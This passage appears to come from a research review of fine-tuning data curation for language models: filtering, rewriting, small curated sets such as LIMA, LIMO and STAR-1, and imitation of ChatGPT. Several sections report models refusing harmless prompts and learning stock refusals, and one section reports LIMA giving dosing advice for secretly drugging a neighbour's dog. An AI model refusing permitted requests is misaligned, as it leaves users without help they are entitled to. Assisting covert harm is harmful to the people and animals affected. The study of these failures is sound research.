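The formula also suggests that the method could favor evasive answers. Suppose the average loss on "That depends on your situation" is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.9 with it, a ratio of 0.95. If the loss on a specific answer about mousetraps falls from 2.5 to 1.5, a ratio of 0.60, the method picks the evasive answer first. The mutual-information method for early chatbots instead favored replies that the prompt made more probable. None of these studies counted how many evasive answers each method selected,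 so the preference for evasive answers remains a prediction.

RDS+, which did best, selects examples by their similarity to sample tasks, not by their quality. It runs each example through the model, averages the model's internal representations, and compares the result with those of the sample tasks. It then cycles through the sample tasks, each time adding the example most similar to the current one. The sample tasks usually came from the same benchmarks as the final test, which gave RDS+ an advantage over methods that don't use sample tasks. When Ivison and colleagues instead used difficult prompts from another benchmark, the average score was still 50.4 on this pool. On a newer pool, the same change lowered the average to 67.3, well below the 74.7 for random selection.

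A developer could perhaps use RDS+ to search for answers similar to a set of direct, complete ones. This might not work, because two examples can be similar just because both are about mice, even if one is evasive.

### Why the results differ

The results on large pools don't directly contradict *AlpaGasus*, because neither large-pool study tested filtering answers by ratings from a stronger model, such as ChatGPT. The closest was SelectIT, one of the six methods Xia and colleagues tried, in which small models rated each example from 1 to 5. Most of the other methods used the model's own probabilities or internal representations. Xia and colleagues left out ratings by stronger models because of their cost, but that reason isn't very convincing. Diddee and Ippolito paid about $13 to have a model rate all of Alpaca, or roughly $240 per million examples of that length.

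Variety matters more in a large pool. Alpaca came from a single source, while large pools mix math, code, conversation and other kinds of data, so a method that takes the highest-scoring examples can end up with too much of one kind. Xia and colleagues tested this by grouping examples by topic and choosing the highest-scoring ones within each group. For one method that had done badly, this raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 47.6 to 52.5, which was still only about the level of random choice (53.0).

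Choosing the longest examples within each group did better for Llama, averaging 56.2 compared with 54.0 for the best random draw. For Qwen2-7B, a stronger base model, it scored 58.2, within the random draws' range of 57.0 to 59.3. Long examples may help most when the base model has more to learn from fine-tuning.

The quality of the original data probably matters too. Removing poor answers can't do much for a dataset that has few of them, and Alpaca had many incorrect or irrelevant ones. But data quality can't be the only factor, because Diddee and Ippolito tested the AlpaGasus filter on Alpaca itself and still found no consistent advantage over random choice after correcting for length.

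### Removing evasive wording

A filter for evasive answers can search for typical phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024) used one in *REInstruct*, where they created training data by having ChatGPT answer questions using passages from web pages. ChatGPT refused to answer when it found too little information in a passage, and its refusals usually began with an apology.

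They kept these refusals in the data for a smaller model they were training to do the same rewriting, so that it could also reject unsuitable passages. They then used simple rules to remove the refusals from the assistant's final training data. The rewriting model sees the passage, so it can learn to refuse when the information is missing. Because the assistant sees only the question, it could have learned from these refusals to apologize in response to ordinary questions.

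The finished assistant had a win rate of 65.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.7% for a model trained only on the initial human-written data. But the difference reflects the whole method, including 32,000 new examples, so we can't tell from it how much removing the apologies helped.

A phrase filter also misses evasive answers that contain no stock phrase, such as the one about how every household handles mice differently. It may delete a useful answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear your dog is ill" and goes on to explain what to do. Deleting every "I don't know" also removes the warranted ones, and a model trained only on definite answers learns to guess when it lacks the answer, as the experiments on unfamiliar questions showed.

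The entropy filter for early chatbots did not need a list of phrases, because it removed any reply that followed many different prompts. It works less well when evasions vary slightly in wording.

The best evidence that changing evasive wording reduces evasion is still Kim and Kim's experiment with rewritten safety answers. They kept the prompts the same and measured unwarranted refusals directly, but none of the large filtering studies did both.

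### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deleting a poor answer also removes its prompt. If people tend to answer difficult or sensitive questions badly, filtering may leave the model with few examples of how to answer them. Rewriting avoids this by keeping the prompt and replacing the answer.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, compared removing poor answers with rewriting them. For each of a set of web documents, one model wrote a question or instruction that the document could answer. Another model rated how well the two matched, and the researchers kept only the pairs with the top score. Llama-2-70B-chat then rewrote each remaining document as a direct answer, with instructions to copy text where possible and avoid adding facts.

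The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Preparation of the web documents | Llama 2 7B, 12,800 examples | Llama 2 70B, 51,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Rewriting only | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Filtering and rewriting | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and doing both helped most, though the differences were small for the 7B model. The gain may depend on the source material. Web pages are rarely written to answer a question, so even a well-matched page usually contains text the user doesn't need. A dataset of answers written for users would need less fixing.

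The rewritten answers averaged 468 tokens, compared with 499 for the web documents after filtering. So GPT-4 doesn't seem to have preferred the new models simply because rewriting had given them longer examples to imitate.

### Better content or a more familiar form?

Rewriting changes both an answer's content and its wording. A model that rewrites a web page might even ignore the page and answer from its own knowledge. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the same 25,600 questions twice, once by rewriting the matching web page and once directly. A model trained on the rewritten pages had a win rate of 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for one trained on the direct answers.

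The direct answers were longer, averaging 567 tokens, so the rewritten ones probably did better because of their content. One of the published examples asks why nobody rides the train in San Jose. The direct answer is longer but shallower, listing eight possible reasons that would fit almost any city, including safety concerns and a lack of Wi-Fi. The rewritten one reports that fewer than 1% of the county's residents use the light rail system and that its trains move slowly through downtown.

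Facts from the web are unfamiliar examples if the model being trained doesn't know them, and it may learn to make up similar details about other cities. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make hallucination more common. The rewriting model also invented things itself. In another published example, it turned a one-sentence announcement of Apple's purchase of the music app Shazam into a full press release, with quotations attributed to both companies' chief executives.

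Wording can matter even when the content stays the same. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* that models often learned reasoning tasks better from answers by GPT-4 or Claude than from human ones. For example, Mistral 7B got 20.6% of algebra problems right after training on human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. Extra detail alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. GPT-4's solutions were about twice as long as the human ones, but when GPT-4 wrote even longer step-by-step solutions, accuracy was only 23.9%.

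Ren and colleagues thought that the form of the answers might be more familiar to the model. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L(\theta)}{T}\right)$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the SFT loss on an answer and $T$ is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its answer, which gave them versions with nearly the same meaning but different perplexity. On algebra, Mistral's accuracy was 30.3% after training on answers with an average perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% after training on answers with an average of 4.66.

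Models trained on the lower-perplexity answers did better in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models, three datasets and answers from both GPT-4 and Claude, though some of the differences were tiny. For Claude, the results for the low-perplexity answers are identical to those for its original answers, so the high-perplexity set may consist of paraphrases. Paraphrasing a proof or calculation can introduce mistakes or make it harder to follow, which could explain some of the difference.

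Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Mistral answered the training questions itself, and GPT-4 then corrected the errors while changing as little as possible. Training on these corrected answers gave 31.4% accuracy on algebra, slightly better than training on GPT-4's own solutions, even though the corrected answers were shorter across the tasks overall. On grade-school math, accuracy was slightly lower, at 56.2% compared with 59.7% for GPT-4's solutions.

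Both the content and the wording of an answer seem to affect how useful it is to learn from. Answers were more useful when they included facts that the rewriting model would not have supplied, and correct solutions were easier to learn from when the wording was familiar. The evidence on wording comes only from reasoning and coding tasks, where a program can check the answer, so it may not apply to tasks such as giving advice about mice.

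A developer who sampled several answers and kept the most familiar one could easily keep an evasive answer over a useful one. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is among the most predictable sentences an assistant produces, so it would have a very low perplexity.

Ren and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on a set of commonsense questions. They trained Mistral on its own answers, keeping only those with the right final choice. It then got 58.6% of new questions right, compared with 68.0% after training on human explanations. They read the training answers and found that many gave bad reasoning for the right choice.

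## What do small, carefully chosen datasets show?

Instead of filtering a large dataset, a team can build a small one using only answers it wants the model to copy. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on exactly 1,000 such examples, with no preference tuning or RL. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format for talking to users (the "superficial alignment hypothesis"), so they expected this small set to be enough.

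### Choosing the thousand answers

The team wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style. They took most of the examples from websites and wrote a fifth themselves.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories written to a given premise | 150 | 274 |
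| Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are so much longer than the rest that they supply about half of the answer tokens.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. Zhou and colleagues selected questions and took the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers.

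A short answer is more likely to be shallow, and one that depends on another answer is incomplete on its own. The rule against the first person probably removed many hedges too, since people often hedge with "I think" or "I'm not sure". But these rules are crude. The length rule would have discarded the good reply to the mouse question, about setting traps along the walls and plugging gaps, because it is only about 210 characters long. The first-person rule removes warranted hedges as well as unwarranted ones.

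Votes were a much worse guide on Reddit. Zhou and colleagues found that people there vote for entertainment, so a witty or sarcastic comment often beats a serious one. For example, a joke about hiring a cat evades the question of how to get rid of mice, even if it gets many votes. The team therefore picked the 150 Reddit stories by hand. They also took 70 questions from the AskReddit forum, without the answers, for use only as test prompts.

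They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format helped. A fixed opening did harm in Kim and Kim's safety data, but there it always led to a refusal rather than an answer.

### Filtered and unfiltered forum answers

The LIMA experiment most relevant to poor reference answers used the smaller 7B LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, and another on 2,000 without those filters. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

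This is good evidence that the choice of answers matters, since the number of examples and the training settings were the same. It doesn't show which property mattered, because the filter changed the answers' length, tone and quality together. Separating their effects would require training a model for each rule, for example one on answers that pass only the length rule.

The grading scale makes the result even harder to interpret. A complete answer that lacked detail could get a 3 and a detailed one a 4, but the top grade required headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A half-point difference could therefore reflect less shallow answers or just a tidier layout, and nobody counted evasive answers.

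Good answers alone weren't enough. A model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles scored lower than the one trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers, probably because every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement.

Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity was a bad guide to the quality of LIMA's answers. As training went on, the model's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's own answers rose too. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

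### What a handful of examples can do

Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote answers that partly or fully declined and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog without the neighbor noticing. LIMA said it had used an antihistamine on dogs before and gave dosing guidelines.

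Zhou and colleagues report no result for a model trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from them. They also didn't test whether LIMA refused harmless prompts that sound harmful.

Other small additions had clearer effects. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the team added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Six examples with formatting requirements taught LIMA to produce documents, such as a marketing plan, with the sections a user had asked for.

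If six good examples can teach a model to follow a structure, a few bad ones might teach it to evade. In a set of 1,000 answers, ten evasive ones about medicine could easily be most of the medical examples. This is only an inference, but it would be easy to test, because a researcher could read every answer in such a set, replace ten of them, retrain the model and count its evasive answers.

### Criticism of LIMA's evidence

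LIMA became famous for a different result. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other assistants.

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

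The paper's abstract adds the first two columns and reports that LIMA's answers were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls this misleading and estimates that without ties LIMA would win only 29% of the time. It also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. They tried the 30 sensitive prompts only on LIMA, so we can't tell whether 80% is a good score. The researchers wrote most of their test prompts themselves.

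Commenters replied that benchmarks such as MMLU measure abilities this kind of training hardly changes, and that human judgments may be more trustworthy than benchmarks whose questions have leaked into training data. They also pointed out that GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so losing to it wasn't a serious failing.

A better reply, I think, is missing from that exchange.

Of the five assistants, only Alpaca 65B started from the same base model as LIMA, so only that comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning data. LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and Alpaca on 52,000, yet LIMA won twice as often as it lost. The experiment with filtered and unfiltered answers doesn't depend on comparisons with other assistants. The objection about safety still applies.

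Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran the missing benchmarks on two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They compared LIMA's data with the much larger datasets that MosaicML had used for the same models. Answers in the MosaicML datasets are usually shorter than a paragraph. In 60.7% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the 30B model trained on LIMA to the one trained on all 56,200 MosaicML examples. The MosaicML-trained model did better on standard benchmarks, and the LIMA model was especially weak at reading comprehension.

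LIMA's data had taught the models to write longer answers, often in bullet points, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may favor such answers. But they found that a model can learn both this style and the short answers in MosaicML's data. When they trained MPT-7B on LIMA plus 5,000 MosaicML examples, its benchmark scores nearly matched those of the model trained on the full MosaicML dataset, and GPT-4 preferred its open-ended answers to those of the LIMA-only model 65.1% of the time. For the 30B model, with 1,000 MosaicML examples added to LIMA, the figure was 46.7%. So short reference answers don't necessarily make a model shallow if the questions need only short answers.

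### The thousand longest answers

LIMA took a lot of manual work to build. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) instead kept the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, which takes almost no manual work. They compared this set with LIMA, with all of Alpaca, and with the 1,000 answers that ChatGPT had rated highest by the AlpaGasus method.

When both models were based on Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the one trained on the longest answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%. Yet ChatGPT had rated most of the longest answers only 3.5 out of 5, so the AlpaGasus cutoff of 4.5 would have excluded them.

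The table shows how often a model judge preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. For the last row, ChatGPT criticized and rewrote each of the longest answers.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% | 3.42% | 3.90% |
| 1,000 highest-rated | 2.69% | 4.91% | 4.87% |
| LIMA | 2.74% | 6.76% | 5.64% |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% | 7.13% | 4.80% |
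| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 11.74% | 8.44% |

Model judges tend to favor long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked in several ways whether length explained their results. They stopped the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. This is a weak control, because a model forced to continue past its natural ending will probably ramble. In a better control, they prompted the Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca to write a certain number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to an average of 197 tokens, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest answers. The judges again preferred the model trained on the longest answers.

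They also collected 425 human judgments, telling the judges to ignore length. The model trained on the longest answers won 71.0% of them against the model trained on all of Alpaca. The study has no human evidence that training on the longest answers beats training on LIMA or on the highest-rated answers.

The comparison with LIMA is mixed. On AlpacaEval, the Llama 2 7B model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model, with answers about a third longer. With Llama 2 13B, the two models' answers were almost equally long, and the LIMA model won. With Mistral, the longest-answers model won even though its answers were shorter. A bias toward length can't explain all of these results, but the results also don't show that picking the longest answers is reliably better than picking by hand.

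### Does longer mean less shallow?

A longer answer has more room for substance, and *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) offers some support for using length as a guide. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into separate features, and finds that longer texts in Alpaca activate more of them, with a correlation of 0.92. But a text that drifts between loosely related topics would also activate many features, so a high count doesn't show that an answer has substance.

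Training Llama 2 7B on Zhao and colleagues' rewritten answers nearly doubled its win rate, from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its own answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The judge may have been responding to better structure as much as to more substance, since the researchers told ChatGPT to preserve the content when rewriting and adjust things like detail and bullet points.

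Other selection methods do well without favoring the longest answers. The answers chosen in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) average 193 tokens, compared with 317 for those chosen by instruction-following difficulty. Judges don't always favor longer answers either. On one test set in *ProDS* (2025), the answers GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected.

Length is therefore reasonable evidence about a large pool of answers but poor evidence about any single one. The good reply to the mouse question, for example, covers traps, bait, gaps and food storage in 39 words. None of these studies measured shallowness directly, which a researcher could do by listing the useful points for each question and counting how many an answer includes.

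### Solutions in five levels of quality

In mathematics, researchers can check whether better reference answers help a model solve more problems correctly, without relying on a judge's taste. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 difficult problems with carefully chosen solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%.

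Ye and colleagues then took 500 of the problems, sorted solutions to them into five levels of quality, and trained a separate model on each level. The lowest-level solutions list the basic steps with little explanation and rarely any checking. The highest-level solutions explain each step, with longer explanations for the difficult ones, and include checks of the results. Accuracy fell with every step down in quality. The model trained on the highest level beat the one trained on the lowest by about 15 percentage points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500, a larger set of problems.

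This is probably the best evidence that shallow reference answers teach shallow behavior, because the problems were the same at every level and a longer answer earns no credit if it is wrong. On AIME24, 15 points is only four or five problems, but the result on MATH500 was in the same direction.

Still, the levels combine explanation, structure and checking, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The solutions came from people and from several models, and some may have been easier to learn from because their wording was more familiar. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer ones, with more words such as "wait" and "maybe". In these solutions "maybe" often marks a point where the model checks its work, whereas in a finished answer it is a hedge. Writing more also lets a model do more calculation. *Select2Reason* (2025) compared the longest, middle and shortest reasoning,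 and adopted picking the longest as a quick rule for choosing examples. Advice about mice may not benefit from extra length in the same way.

Copying can also make a model worse. When Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath dataset, its average score on ten tests fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. They blame the uncurated reasoning in those solutions, although the problems were different too. The choice of problems clearly matters. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, replacing easy problems with competition problems improved the AIME24 result by 16%, to 51.5%.

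Training on a small, carefully chosen dataset works only if the model already has the underlying ability. An older Qwen model of the same size, trained on the same 817 examples, reached only 10.0% on AIME24.

### A thousand safety examples

Carefully chosen examples can still teach unwarranted refusals. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy before answering. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the relevant policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team kept 1,000 of these, balanced across subjects and sources.

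*STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned five reasoning models on this set. On average, the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response rose by 40 percentage points, while accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 1.1. The quality of the examples mattered here too. The 7B model responded safely to 93.3% of harmful prompts after training on the top-scoring examples, but to 83.9% after training on 1,000 examples whose average score was 7.7, according to the paper's extended version. With a rival dataset of 40,000 examples, the share was 70.6%.

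But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, two of the models wrongly refused an average of 31.1% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues don't give the rate before training, so we can't tell how much of this came from their data.

The dataset does have features that other experiments have linked to the problem. All 1,000 requests are harmful, so a model that refuses everything could fit the answers well. The extended version includes a sample answer that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", the kind of stock opening that spread to harmless prompts in Kim and Kim's experiments. GPT-4o could give such an answer full marks, because it scores each example separately and the fault is that the dataset lacks harmless requests.

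Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced unwarranted refusals. GPT-4o turned the harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and 915 of the resulting examples passed a check for safety and helpfulness. With these included, the two models avoided unwarranted refusal 78.1% of the time, but safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### How far small sets reach

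Studies repeatedly find that small curated sets rival large ones, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026). Repetition may be part of the reason. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over a small set of reasoning examples beat fewer passes over a larger one. When training Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues made 15 passes over each set of 1,000 examples but only three over all of Alpaca, so their comparison with the full dataset, unlike their comparison with LIMA, tests the number of passes as well as the choice of answers.

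In some cases, a small dataset works well even when its examples are chosen at random. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) describes HyTuning, a method for training with few reference solutions. In specialized subjects, HyTuning with 100 randomly chosen solutions reached 90% to 98% of the accuracy of ordinary training on the complete set. Choosing the 100 by quality improved the results further, and on two benchmarks they matched the results with 1,000 solutions.

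More data does help when the goal is to improve at a task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance on task benchmarks kept improving as a power law in the number of examples, for several sizes of Llama and Mistral models. LIMA measured its plateau with ChatGPT's helpfulness grades, so both results can be right. A model may learn how an assistant talks from 1,000 examples and keep improving at mathematics with many more.

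The benefit of extra examples also depends on the subject. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on 15,000 examples instead of 5,000 lowered the loss on held-out answers by about 20% for a dataset on leasing and 8% for one on security. The reductions were nearly the same across three model sizes.

Curation can remove too much. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) is a dataset about traditional Indian knowledge, and its developers trained models on several versions of it. A panel of five model judges gave 6.39 to the model trained on 13,882 examples and 6.33 after the developers expanded the set to 20,000, some of them noisy. When they cut it to 7,130 carefully chosen examples, the score fell to 6.12, although the data had improved on several measures of quality. The differences are small, but deleting good answers leaves a model with fewer to learn from.

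## What can copying pass on about helpfulness, and what can it not?

Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model is trained on encyclopedias, advice columns, forum arguments and evasive press statements, and can continue text in the style of any of them. On this view, fine-tuning mostly selects which of these styles the model answers in.

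### Selecting a style, good or bad

Taken strictly, the hypothesis describes a base model as a mixture of styles:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s w_s \, p(y \mid x, s)$$

Here $w_s$ is the chance that the model answers in style $s$, and $p(y \mid x, s)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in that style. Fine-tuning would change only the weights $w_s$. That would explain why 1,000 examples can be enough, since the model would have little left to learn.

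The formula doesn't favor good styles. If a thorough style and an evasive one both start with a weight of 5%, and examples of each are equally easy to recognize, selecting either style takes the same number of examples. A style that was more common in pretraining would need fewer. So if a few good answers are enough to change a model's style, a few poor ones may be too.

The hypothesis is partly reassuring because, if only the weights change, a model that has learned to evade the question about mice still has everything it needs to answer it.

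Fine-tuning seems to leave much of a model unchanged. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of base models and their fine-tuned versions at each layer, or successive step in processing text. In OLMo 2 32B, the similarity score (1 is a perfect match) stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The last layers are closest to the choice of words, so this is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning mainly changed style.

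But the layers that change most may not be the ones that matter most for ability. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model on grade-school math, updating only the middle layers gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for updating every layer. Updating only the first or last fifth of the layers did worse. If learning to solve these problems only meant learning a style, updating the last layers should have been enough.

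### What copies of ChatGPT picked up

If fine-tuning passes on style but not knowledge, a weak model that copies a strong one should end up sounding like it but lacking its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found something very close to that in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

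About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The table shows how closely the copies matched ChatGPT's style. The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer to each prompt.

| | LLaMA before copying | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
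|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copies sounded fully authoritative after 20 million tokens, well before they had learned when to write a list.

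The copies didn't gain ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7B model and from 20% to 15% for the 13B model. The copies also did no better than their base models on MMLU or a coding test. In one published example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The copy's answer is structured like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but Gudibande and colleagues call its content completely inaccurate.

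The raters presumably missed errors like these because checking them takes expertise or time. They could also miss shallowness, since a list and a confident summary make an answer look thorough even when the list is padding.

The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model trained to chat can fail it even if it has retained the fact. The researchers suspect that conversational training data don't suit the format of such tests. When they trained the models on about 6,000 short trivia questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, accuracy rose to 22% and 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%.

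"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports that models answered more Natural Questions correctly after training on about 6,000 similar examples generated by ChatGPT, and takes this as evidence that copying works for narrow tasks. But 6,000 answers could hardly have contained the facts needed for most of the test questions. More likely, the models learned to give short answers from knowledge they already had. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis better than the idea that ChatGPT passed on its knowledge.

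The copies picked up ChatGPT's caution along with its tone. When given provocative text to continue, they produced less toxic output the longer they trained, and they learned to abstain much as ChatGPT did. A developer who copies a model therefore gets its refusal habits without choosing them. The study didn't include harmless prompts that sound harmful, so we can't tell whether the copies also learned to refuse harmless requests.

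Later results on distillation, training one model on a stronger one's output, are more encouraging. Training on the LIMO solutions, some of them written by other models, more than tripled a Qwen model's accuracy on competition mathematics, which is hard to explain as a change of style alone. The solutions include reasoning steps, and a model can learn a way of reasoning and apply it to new problems, though this won't help it work out the title of a film it has never come across.

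In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data. That conclusion has held up well. An older Qwen model did far worse than the newer one after both were trained on the same LIMO solutions.

### Training on answers without the questions

Copying an answer might seem to teach a model two things, how to write such an answer and which questions call for it. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, separated them by leaving the questions out. In their method, Response Tuning, each training example consists of a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer. The loss is the same as in SFT, except that the prompt $x$ is missing:

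$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model trained on answers alone gets questions only when people start using it, but this training still turned base models into usable assistants. Three students rated answers to 805 prompts and found only 5% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable. After training on Alpaca's answers alone, 97% were acceptable, compared with 99% after ordinary SFT on prompts and answers. The gap was larger for Dolly (87% against 96%) and LIMA (87% against 93%).

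The prompts did help models meet more of each request. On a test that breaks requests into separate requirements, Llama met 77% of them after ordinary training on Alpaca and 69% after training on the answers alone. One model trained without prompts put keywords before a set of questions when the user had asked for the keywords to come after. Leaving out part of what a user asked for is one way an answer can be shallow.

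The depth of the answers depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-4 rated the depth of Llama's answers at 3.52 after ordinary training on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, and at 2.69 after training on Dolly's human-written ones. When the prompts were left out of training, the ratings were 3.26 and 2.49. Switching datasets therefore changed the rating by about 0.8, while removing the prompts lowered it by 0.2 to 0.3. GPT-4 may have favored its own writing, and this Alpaca set is more than three times the size of Dolly, but the pattern is what we would expect if models learn shallowness from the answers themselves.

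A model can pick up a response style even from text that doesn't answer a prompt. An and colleagues also trained Llama on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had edited for readability and tone. The model replied appropriately to many kinds of prompts, and its replies were concise, like the passages.

### Answers as carriers of policy

A model can also learn when to refuse from answers alone. An and colleagues added refusals to 1,000 answers from LIMA, choosing ones that explained the safety policy behind them. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then refused harmful prompts from four benchmarks and harmless ones from XSTest.

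| Refusals added | Trained on answers only: harmful | harmless | Trained with prompts: harmful | harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 12% | 26% | 6% |
| 100 | 56% | 23% | 72% | 12% |
| 200 | 72% | 25% | 80% | 14% |
| 500 | 85% | 29% | 77% | 13% |

With 500 refusals added, a third of the training answers were refusals, and no example showed what kind of request had led to one. The model still refused 85% of the harmful prompts and only 29% of the harmless ones, even though XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to sound harmful. If it had learned only how often to refuse, it would have refused a third of each.

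Bayes' rule suggests how this could work:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y) \, p(x \mid y)$$

Training on answers alone can teach a model $p(y)$, how likely an assistant is to give each answer. The base model already estimates $p(x \mid y)$, which questions would lead to a given answer, fairly well. "I can't help with that" fits almost any request, so making it more probable should produce refusals to all kinds of requests. Training on a refusal that explains why counterfeiting money is illegal should have little effect on other prompts, because that answer fits little besides a request for help with counterfeiting.

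This is an idealized account of what fine-tuning does, but it agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that refusals that name the request spread less than stock refusals. An and colleagues used only refusals with explanations. Repeating their experiment with stock refusals would test this directly.

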